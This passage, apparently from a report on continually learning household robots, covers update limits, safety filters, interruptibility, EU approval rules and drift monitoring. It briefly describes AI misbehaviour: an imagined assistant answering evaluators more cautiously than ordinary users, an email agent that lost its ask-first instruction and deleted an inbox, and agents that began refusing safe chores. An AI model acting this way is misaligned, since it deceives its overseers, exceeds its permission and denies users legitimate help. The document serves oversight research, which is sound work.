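Before deployment, the maker can also list in the specification what the robot may adapt and how much change is acceptable. The kitchen robot might be free to change the order of its chores and which hand it uses, but not which rooms it enters, and a rise of two percentage points in any violation rate would count as a failure. If the specification doesn't cover a change, the family or the maker needs to decide whether to accept it, and the specification should record that decision with its date.

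## Limiting what learning can change

Tests reveal drift only after it has happened. A maker can also decide in advance what learning may change, from nothing to everything except a safety mechanism outside the policy.

### From no learning to free learning

| Update policy | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after release | All goal drift, if the memory is frozen too | The robot never adapts to its home | The home changes, or the goal was already wrong |
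| Learning off the robot, with tested releases | Untested weights reaching a home | Testing time before each release | The tests leave out the situation that matters |
| Frozen core with a small adaptable part | Changes to most of the network | Some skills may be out of reach | A small part can change behaviour a great deal |
| Bounded distance from an approved checkpoint | Large changes in behaviour | Large improvements | A small change can break an important rule |
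| Free learning behind a run-time safety filter | Violations the filter can measure | Tasks the filter blocks | Nobody can define the rule for the filter |

Freezing everything can be expensive. Frozen at release, the phone-packing robots would have missed the large gain they got from fleet training.

Tested releases keep most of that gain but slow it down. Once the maker has results for the delivered robot, even the shorter test, which uses only temptations, takes about five hours for each new version. A maker could run that test daily, but some fleet systems can send out new weights every few seconds, which is too often to test each version.

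The maker can freeze the core of the network and train only a small addition to it, as LoRA does. Coursey and colleagues describe a related family of methods that add new parts to a network to reduce forgetting. If the addition stays separate, removing it restores the delivered policy exactly. But the addition's size is a poor guide to how much it can change behaviour. In the Craftax experiment, transplanting at most 1% of the weights gave an agent a different objective.

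A maker can instead limit the change in behaviour. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper without experiments, suggest keeping exploration within a small distance ε of known safe behaviours. One way to make this exact is to require that, in every situation, the current policy and the approved checkpoint never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of actions. If the home has not changed, a task with T decisions then satisfies:

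violation rate now ≤ violation rate at approval + Tε

Suppose a kitchen task takes 200 decisions and the maker wants a rate that starts at 1% to stay at or below 3%. Then ε can be at most 0.02/200, or 0.0001. Under that limit, the robot could change how often it picks up a plate with its left hand by at most 0.01 percentage points, so it could hardly learn anything.

A looser limit allows learning but no longer guarantees the 3%. Limiting the average change doesn't work either, because a robot can start opening bags while barely changing on average. Elastic weight consolidation is looser still, since it penalises changes to important weights without capping them.

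Sheth and colleagues also propose a budget for how much can change from one version to the next. Small permitted changes can add up, so the maker should also limit the total distance from the approved checkpoint.

### How a control barrier function works

A run-time safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, ideally with the closest safe alternatives. Because the filter is separate from the policy, it can apply the same rule whatever the policy has learned, putting safety above every other purpose as a hard hierarchy does.

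Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions for which:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it.

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If x is the distance between them, h = x − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(x − 0.5). The table uses α = 2 per second and a policy that always commands 1 metre per second.

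| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter has no effect until the robot is 1 metre from the person. From then on, h shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t), where t is in seconds. After one second the robot is 0.57 metres away, and it never quite reaches 0.5. Even if further training made the policy output a speed of 3 metres per second, the filter would still keep the robot from reaching the same 0.5-metre limit.

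An arm can hit things with any part of its surface, so Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, apply the condition at many points spread over the arm and any object it is holding. At each moment, their filter searches for joint speeds that meet the condition at all these points while keeping the arm as close as possible to the policy's planned path.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which the one-dimensional example can illustrate:

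- **The sensors are accurate.** If the camera places the person 20 centimetres too far away, the robot stops at 0.3 metres.
- **The filter runs often enough.** If it ran once a second, a robot 1 metre away could move at the permitted 1 metre per second until the next check, and would hit the person. With 20 checks a second, it would move only 5 centimetres between checks.
- **A safe action exists.** If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(x − 0.5) − 1. At 0.75 metres, the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second, which it can't do with a wall behind it.
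- **The motors do what the filter commands.** A heavy robot that needs time to brake has to start slowing down earlier, so its h must include the braking distance.

### Why a bag is harder than a person

A force limit can work like a distance limit. If the robot may press with at most 50 newtons, h is 50 minus the measured force. Suppose the surface pushes back with 5 newtons for every millimetre the robot presses into it. With α = 2, the robot may press forward at up to 20 millimetres per second at first contact, and at up to 10 once the force reaches 25 newtons. The filter needs a force sensor and a reasonable estimate of how stiff the surface is.

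The rule "Do not open bags" has no such ready-made number. To use a barrier function, someone has to define a quantity that the robot can measure and that falls towards zero before a bag opens. The distance between the gripper and the nearest bag would be easy to use, but keeping the gripper 10 centimetres away would also stop the robot from lifting a closed bag onto a chair, which the family allows it to do.

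Recognising the bag is a separate problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, point out that traditional geometric barriers treat every object as an obstacle, whatever its role in the task. Their filter uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to obstruct the arm, encloses it in an ellipsoid and keeps the gripper out. They prove that the gripper cannot hit the object, but only if the model has identified it correctly and the ellipsoid encloses all of it, so the proof does not cover a bag that the model fails to identify.

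Researchers have begun to use barrier functions for rules that depend on meaning, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes in its review of earlier filters. One approach is to learn h from examples. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) did this for the rule that a robot must not spill the contents of an open bag, which would be very hard to write as a formula. People labelled camera images as spilled or not spilled, and the system then learned to predict how close each possible action would bring the robot to a spill.

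The same approach might work for opening bags, since cameras can usually detect whether a bag is open, but the maker would need labelled examples of bags being opened, and a learned h has no formal guarantee. The filter would also need information about whose bag it is and what the family has asked for, because the robot is allowed to open the bread bag when someone wants toast.

### Tests on physical robots

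Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a physical robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. They had deliberately trained its policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. With each filter, the arm made 20 attempts from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a cautious policy when danger is near | 0% | 62% | 38% |
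| Learned barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Both filters prevented every spill, but the switching filter did so by stopping the arm from lifting the bag, while the barrier function steered the arm towards a safe way to lift it. From the starting position where the unfiltered arm always spilled the sweets, the barrier function produced a safe lift every time. From another starting position, it produced one only 40% of the time, partly because it sometimes pushed the arm into positions the policy had not encountered in training.

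With only 60 attempts from three starting positions, the true spill rate could still be 5% or higher.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter partly on the task policy's actions and assumed that this policy would not change. When they left those actions out, the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials with a deliberately unsafe lift. Unlike a hand-written distance limit, a learned filter could fail in a similar way if the policy learns movements outside the filter's training examples, so the maker should retest the filter after each update.

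Wilkinson and colleagues ran their filter on a physical arm in cluttered scenes, with moving obstacles and people interfering, but their success rates come from simulation. There, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. About one simulated run in eleven still had a collision, even though the filter mathematically guarantees safety under the right conditions.

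Avoiding danger is not always enough to keep a robot safe. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested safety filters on a four-legged Unitree robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. Across 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, the robot rarely completed the jump with a filter that only avoided danger. Another filter got it across more often but did not protect it during landing. A filter that required the robot to cross and then remain safe did significantly better, and the physical robot also crossed and landed safely when using this filter.

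A filter can also hide what the policy has learned. *CBF-RL* (2025) points out that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn the constraint itself, in which case the robot always needs the filter. Its method uses the filter during training and adds a reward for safe behaviour. A physical humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter at run time. But the constraint is then stored in the policy's weights, and later training could weaken it. A robot that keeps learning should therefore have the filter both during training and in operation.

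### How interruptions enter a robot's learning

People also step in by pressing a stop button or taking control of the robot. If the robot learns from what happens next, the interruption can change how it behaves later.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important task of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is now worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns an unintended preference for staying inside and sorting.

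Their solution has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own actions rather than as an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as going back inside.

The second part is to use a learning rule that ignores these forced actions. Two standard rules both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. They differ in the value towards which they move that estimate:

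- Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

Suppose the task ends after one box and there is no discount. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or go back in for a reward of 0. Half the time, an interruption forces it back in. Q-learning values going outside at 1, the value of the better option, while Sarsa values it at 0.5, the average of what actually happens. Sorting inside is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out, but the Sarsa robot stays inside.

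Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take.

Q-learning needs the first part of the solution as well. If the system records that the robot chose to carry a box and received nothing, Q-learning also lowers the value of carrying to 0.5. The same could happen in a fleet if an operator stops an attempt for an unrelated reason and the system records it as a failure.

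The proofs concern idealised learners with a finite number of states, not physical robots. They also require the robot to keep exploring, which it can't do if people always stop it in the same situation. The proofs therefore assume that the stop button sometimes has no effect, though less and less often. One schedule that satisfies the proof has a failure probability of up to 1/log t after t steps, which is still 7% after a million. No maker could accept that near people, so the button has to work every time, even if the robot then learns less about places where people always stop it.

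Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense. PPO, which trained the simulated cheetahs and ants, is one such method, and others are common in robotics.

They also assume that the reward is already correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from being stopped. That holds in the rain example. But when someone stops the kitchen robot because it is opening a bag, the family wants it to learn from the correction. If someone stops it because a child has run in, it should not learn to avoid clearing plates. The robot should therefore record why someone stopped it, and the maker should train only on stops meant as corrections. Otherwise the robot may become too reluctant to act, like the agents that stored only refusals and began to decline safe chores.

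Some stops are predictable, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. The robot should prepare for these by putting down any glasses it is holding, but Orseau and Armstrong note that this may require a completely different solution.

A robot's stop mechanism must not depend on anything the robot can lose or rewrite. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about a software-only email agent that had instructions to ask before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its memory. It then began deleting its user's inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

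### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that there is a basic tension between controlling an open-ended learner and letting it be creative, so all these limits may also reduce its creativity. In ordinary training, designers reward roughly the outcome they want. In open-ended learning, they only set up incentives, such as a reward for novelty, and hope that something useful results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy. The agents that emerge may also develop incentives of their own, just as people have appetites that no longer serve survival.

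Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between freedom and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which leads to rapid progress but may also produce new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which seems likely to hold back the technology. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations on how to balance the two.

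Sheth and colleagues continue the argument with a stricter definition of novelty, based on an observer who stops learning about a system at some point. The system produces novelty only if, however far ahead the observer looks, something later will be even harder to predict. By this definition, a limit that made all of a robot's future behaviour predictable would end open-ended learning. They conclude that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at the same time, and that the balance should depend on what is at stake, with tighter limits for a robot than for a game.

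They also consider the objection that limits on open-ended systems may not work, or may be so restrictive that they destroy the benefits. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions. This addresses the worry about lost benefits, but it doesn't show that the limits would work.

The conflict is strongest for limits on all behaviour, such as the bound that let the kitchen robot change its choice of hand by only 0.01 percentage points. It is much weaker for a limit on one measurable outcome. A robot that must stay at least half a metre from people could still discover new ways to stack crockery for years. But this kind of limit can't cover outcomes that nobody has thought to prohibit, or that nobody can define well enough for a filter.

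Ecoffet and colleagues describe the problem of "selective discovery", which means finding useful behaviours without ever trying disastrous ones. They suggest starting with a simulated test in which a robot must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. The problem is harder for a real robot, because it has to drop a glass to find out what happens when it does.

This suggests choosing where the kitchen robot may be creative. It could practise freely on plastic dishes in a corner with no bags, with a filter that limits distance and force. The maker would then test any learned behaviour before allowing it in the rest of the home.

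## Approving a robot that will go on learning

Before a robot goes on sale, its maker, and sometimes an outside body, must decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. For most machines, that evidence comes from tests on the finished product. A robot that goes on learning will change after those tests, so its approval also has to cover what it may become.

### How a test result goes out of date

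The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. Because the model is frozen, users get the same version that the evaluators tested. A model that learns from its users is not frozen, so after a few months those users have a version that nobody has evaluated.

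The post describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning. It learns how to attack software from security researchers who discuss the subject for good reasons. It also refuses less often, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It may also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. Later tests would then no longer show how it treats ordinary users.

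*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the problem the loss of a "last-mover advantage". At present, developers do safety training and testing last, so no later learning can undo them. In a continual learner, the latest changes come from whatever job it is doing. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but nobody screens what a robot learns from in a family's home.

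The Oxford post limits its argument to changing weights. It treats memory as a smaller problem, because someone can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. But deletion only helps once somebody has found the harmful entry. Zhao and colleagues' tests of household agents showed that a result obtained with an empty memory can also go out of date.

Testing a robot with invented lessons before delivery only partly solves the problem, because real memories build on one another. A lesson from March changes what the kitchen robot does in April, which leads to another lesson in May, and a tester would struggle to invent such a chain realistically. The alternative is to test copies of robots already in use, which costs more.

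In her slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually and warns that a model may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly. In her abstract for a later talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, she notes that many evaluation techniques assume a single static model. That assumption can fail for household robots, since each may have its own memory and so can differ from the others and change over time.

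The cost of testing depends heavily on how many of the robots differ from one another. The kitchen robot's shorter test costs about $200 in labour. If the robots in 1,000 homes share the same weights and have no memories, one test covers them all. If each robot has its own memory and the maker tests every one monthly, the labour costs about $200,000 a month.

### How much of a test small updates preserve

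*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also contains the best reply to this pessimism. The risks are much smaller if updates are bounded, meaning that the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the version developers tested, and legible, meaning that people can read what it has learned. Making updates reversible also helps. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests before release will be enough for systems that learn through text and stay within tight bounds.

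Suppose the kitchen robot has frozen weights and may store up to 50 lessons, each a single sentence. The maker can read every lesson, test only the ones that might affect a constraint, and delete them all to restore the robot it originally tested. The original test result remains useful because it describes a state the robot can return to.

This reply is sound, with some qualifications. A person may read a lesson such as "emptying the bag made clearing up faster" and not predict its effects. A limit on the number of lessons gives little protection if one lesson is enough to change behaviour, as a single refund apparently was for the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested. Deleting a lesson restores the robot but doesn't undo any damage it did in the meantime, such as breaking a vase.

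Updates to a network's weights are hard to interpret, so fleet learning needs a different solution. According to the post, AI companies will probably keep their least restricted learners internal and release snapshots as often as they can test them. For the kitchen robot, this means the tested releases described earlier, which restore the freeze. Competition could make companies less patient, particularly if less restricted systems turn out to be much more capable.

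Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's answers stay consistent when something irrelevant changes. Such tests might still work after the rules change. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. Likewise, the kitchen robot should treat a closed bag the same way whatever its colour. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied the method to continual learning, and that it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

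### What the approval file should contain

The Oxford post proposes limits on how far a system may move from its tested state, automatic re-evaluation when it exceeds them, logs of what it has learned, and a stated period for which each evaluation is valid. It says none of these ideas is fully developed. A maker could still include them in a file that accompanies the robot, along with a saved copy of the system to return to and the name of someone who can stop the learning.

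| Entry | Example for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| What the approval covers | One version of the weights, the memory at delivery, the missions and priorities, and one version of the safety filter |
| Permitted range of change | Order of chores, choice of hand and grip on new crockery, but no new rooms and no violation rate more than 2 percentage points above delivery |
| Re-test triggers | New weights, unusual feedback, a new gripper, a change to the safety filter, or a stored rule that contains "always" |
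| Expiry date | Four months after the last full test |
| Last approved checkpoint | A complete copy that an engineer has loaded and run on the current hardware |
| Update log | The date, origin and content of every stored lesson and weight release |
| Person who may stop learning | A named engineer and a deputy, plus a switch for the family |

The maker can base the approval's expiry date on how fast the violation rate rose in earlier versions. If the rate is 1% at approval, the limit is 3%, and the fastest earlier rise was 0.25 percentage points a month, the robot would reach the limit after eight months at that pace. Setting the approval to expire after four months leaves a margin. The re-test triggers are for sudden changes.

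Stopping the learning is different from stopping the robot, because with learning off, the kitchen robot can still wash dishes with the abilities it has. In a fleet, the engineer must also be able to stop new weights from reaching the robots, and should not need permission from the team responsible for raising the robots' success rate.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's main law on machine safety is a directive from 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe.

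The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but neither its main list of definitions nor the one in its safety annex defines the phrase. In a commercial blog post, Cristal Standards (2025) interprets it as covering most components based on machine learning, including those that stop learning before sale. A narrower reading would cover only components that keep changing after sale. The post has no legal authority, but it shows that companies can disagree about the phrase's meaning.

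Whether a robot uses machine learning to ensure safety functions affects who assesses it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in, but only those systems need the assessment. A safety function serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails, so learning to stack plates does not by itself put a robot in either category.

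| Design | Does machine learning ensure a safety function? | Assessment under these two categories |
|---|---|---|
| A learning policy behind a fixed, hand-written distance filter | No | The maker's own |
| A network that detects people and keeps learning | Yes | Third party |
| The same network, frozen before sale | Yes | Depends on what "self-evolving" means |

For the second design, the maker can choose to have an outside body examine a representative robot, approve the maker's whole quality system, or verify an individual machine.

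Whoever does the assessment, the Machinery Regulation sets requirements that bear directly on learning:

- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
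- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years from each upload.

The first requirement resembles the permitted range in the approval file, and the fourth resembles the approved checkpoint. The second is hard to apply to an open-ended learner. A maker might define the task as "practise with plastic dishes in this corner", but the requirement doesn't specify how broad the definition may be.

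### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, addresses continual learning more directly. Three of its articles matter most here, and all concern AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk:

- Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. A fleet that trains on its own wrongly labelled successes is an example.
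- Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a continually learning system do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.
- Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan.

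In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act, including these three articles, no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines such as robots.

Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 43, which contains the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance, is not among the articles the Commission must reflect. The exemption therefore has no guaranteed counterpart for robots, although the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification includes a similar idea.

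| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its own rules on self-evolving behaviour | Not changed by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as certain biometric systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and, at the latest, the new AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2027 for AI in products |

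For up to 18 months, makers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's short rules on learning without the more detailed ones. EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under that Regulation yet. Products that meet these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. In the meantime, makers may use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once those exist. Before the Omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers without such standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability.

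The Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template under the AI Act. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template, which a robot's maker could use as a starting point.

### Approving a plan for change

US medical-device law offers a more developed model. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects on benefit and risk. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

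The scheme does not cover kitchen robots, but a robot's maker could copy its structure. A plan might allow retraining for new crockery, require every new version to pass the bag tests, and rule out any change to the safety filter. The AI Act similarly exempts changes determined in advance. But under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that assesses its own robot also decides which changes count as planned, and no regulator has to agree beforehand.

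Robot safety standards are more useful for the parts of a robot that learning does not change. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. ISO 25785-1, still in preparation when last reported, is for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. NVIDIA, which makes computers for robots, takes part in that work and describes ISO/IEC TS 22440 as an emerging standard for functional safety and AI. Functional safety concerns whether protective systems work when needed.

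NVIDIA's hardware puts safety functions in a section of the chip that has separate power and clocks and is physically isolated from the main processors. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building this hardware into its system for detecting people. This design suits a robot that keeps learning, because a maker can certify the isolated part and leave it alone while the policy changes. These are the vendor's descriptions, however, and isolation does not stop a learned person detector from making mistakes.

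### Which changes would need a new assessment

The kitchen robot may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and its definitions leave unclear whether a robot that clears kitchens is a household appliance. If it is, the AI Act's high-risk rules could still apply through the law on radio equipment, but only if, among other conditions, the robot needs a third-party assessment because of risks to health and safety. Under the Omnibus, an assessment concerned only with matters like radio interference is not enough. The EU's general product safety law would still apply to risks that no more specific law covers.

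If the Machinery Regulation applies, a new assessment depends on whether there has been a "substantial modification". To count as one, a change must come after the sale, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and the machine must therefore need either new protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or strength. The table applies these conditions to changes the kitchen robot might learn. The middle column follows the approval file, which can be stricter than the law.

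| Learned change | Under the approval file | Under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its left hand for plates | Nothing until the next scheduled test | No new assessment |
| Handles a new dishwasher, as planned | Test before release | The original risk assessment should cover it |
| Opens shopping bags more often | Stop learning and restore the checkpoint | Usually no new assessment, because opening a bag seldom injures anyone |
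| Enters the study | Stop learning and restore the checkpoint | A breach if the study is outside the defined movement space |
| Swings knives faster near people | Stop the robot | The maker must correct it, but a new assessment is uncertain |
| Gets worse at detecting children | Stop the robot | The maker must correct it, and a third party may have to reassess the detector |

The law is much narrower than the family's specification, as the bags show. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a loss of privacy is not a hazard. Opening a bag that holds medicine or a child's allergy-safe food could create one, even though the robot has learned the same movement.

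The example of the knives shows a gap in the definition of a substantial modification. The change is dangerous and nobody planned it, but it would not meet that definition if the remedy were to retrain the policy rather than add a protective device. The maker would still have to correct, withdraw or recall any robot it had reason to believe no longer complied, and tell the authorities if the robot endangered people.

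It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification that the robot learned. The Regulation treats a person or company that carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer, with an exception for non-professional users who modify their own machines. That exception would protect a family that taught its robot a dangerous habit. If the habit came from training on data pooled from other people's kitchens, the obvious candidate is the maker, which sent out the weights. If one robot stored the lesson by itself, no person or company has clearly carried out a modification.

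Such a lesson might not appear in the required records either. The five-year log covers interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, and a sentence the robot writes into its own memory may be neither. The one-year record covers only the decisions of safety systems. A maker that wants to explain such a change later therefore needs the fuller update log in the approval file.

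## Watching the robot at work and finding the cause of a change

The kitchen robot could change more than permitted in the weeks or months between scheduled tests without anyone noticing. The maker can use evidence from the robot's daily work to decide when to test early and where to look for the cause of a change.

### Adding up small signs of change

Sequential change detection examines results as they arrive and raises an alarm once they provide enough evidence of a change. The best-known method is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for results that are either good or bad:

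Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

- after a violation, W = ln(θ₁/θ₀)
- after a clean task, W = ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀))

S is the running sum, θ₀ is the normal violation rate and θ₁ is the rate the chart should detect. The kitchen robot's violation rate was 1% at delivery and its limit is 3%, so each violation adds 1.10 to the sum and each clean task subtracts 0.02. The sum never falls below zero, so a long clean record cannot offset later violations.

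Suppose the alarm threshold is 4. One violation raises the sum from zero to 1.10, and 55 clean tasks bring it back. Four violations set off the alarm if fewer than 20 clean tasks in total fall between them. At a violation rate of 1%, the sum tends to fall by about 0.009 per task. At 3%, it tends to rise by about 0.013 per task, so it takes roughly 300 tasks to reach 4. A robot that clears up after three meals a day would take about 100 days to reach the threshold and would commit about nine violations in that time.

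A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The figures in this table are approximate, and the listed delays are slightly too high because the calculation ignores the floor at zero.

| Alarm threshold | Delay after a rise to 3% | Average interval between false alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 230 tasks | 2,700 tasks |
| 4 | 300 tasks | 8,000 tasks |
| 5 | 380 tasks | 23,000 tasks |
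| 6 | 460 tasks | 62,000 tasks |

Each extra unit of threshold adds about 76 tasks to the delay and nearly triples the interval between false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a general guarantee that the interval is at least e to the power of the threshold. At a threshold of 4 that is only 55 tasks, which is far too conservative to be useful here. According to the paper, Moustakides proved in 1986 that this kind of chart is optimal by a worst-case measure of delay if both rates are known. The maker therefore needs more data or a different signal to detect changes much faster, because a better formula can't help much.

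Other robots can provide more data. A group of 100 robots with the same weights would complete 300 tasks a day, and a chart of their combined results could detect a rise to 3% in about a day. With a threshold of 4, the chart would also give a false alarm every 27 days. Raising the threshold to 6 would lengthen the time between false alarms to about seven months and delay detection by only another half a day. A combined chart is poor at detecting drift through memory, because a bad lesson in one robot's memory hardly affects the average of 100 robots.

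### How slow drift escapes the chart

The sum trends upward only if the violation rate is above about 1.8%. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, clean tasks still lower the sum more than violations raise it, on average, so the chart raises an alarm only if several violations happen to occur close together. This may be acceptable when the limit is 3%. If the rate keeps rising, it will eventually pass 1.8% and the chart will raise an alarm.

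The maker loses that safeguard by continually updating θ₀, just as monthly comparisons can hide slow drift. Suppose the rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, and each month the maker resets θ₀ to the previous month's rate and θ₁ to three times that. The sum then never trends upward, so the rate still counts as normal on the chart when it reaches 3% after eight months.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) demonstrates the same problem in a simulation of software updates and calls it "bio-creep". Each proposed version was slightly worse than the last on one measure and better on another by half that amount. A policy that compared each version only with the most recently approved one consistently let the software deteriorate. Policies that compared each version with every earlier approved version kept the deterioration under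 control.

An alarm threshold that adjusts itself carries a similar risk. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes one for groups of software agents, to keep the long-run alarm rate at a chosen level. If drift persists, the threshold may rise until alarms become rare again. The household robot's chart should have a fixed threshold and a θ₀ measured at delivery.

### What to record when violations are rare or unseen

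The chart also depends on somebody noticing the violations. If the family notices only half of them, the recorded rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5% when the true rate rises from 1% to 3%. Since 1.5% is below 1.8%, a chart set for the true rates would probably not signal a change for a long time. The maker should set θ₀ and θ₁ from the rates it can observe, and also record other signs of change.

| Record | Possible sign of drift | How it can mislead |
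|---|---|---|
| Use of time | Spare hours spent near bags rise from 2% to 15% | Some of the time may be random exploration |
| Self-set goals | "Open bag" appears in the list of stored goals | The robot may never act on it |
| Retrieved memories | A lesson about emptying bags comes up in one task out of five | The lesson may not have affected the action |
| Human corrections | The family stops the robot three times a week instead of once | People may stop correcting a habit they have got used to |

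A fall in the family's corrections could mean that the robot has improved or that the family has given up correcting it. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with military systems, where people approve more recommendations when the system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. Asking the family to review a few recorded tasks each month would help show which has happened.

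The update log should record each lesson's origin when the robot stores the lesson, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Richard and colleagues found that deployed systems seldom record this information. A log of retrieved lessons shows which ones were available when the robot acted, but an experiment is needed to find out which one changed its behaviour.

### Monitors that watch each task

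Automatic monitors can check more tasks than a family can. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check an explicit specification from those that rely on indirect signs of error. A program that compares the robot's position log with the boundaries of the study is a simple example of the first kind. Several recent monitors for learned policies rely on indirect signs.

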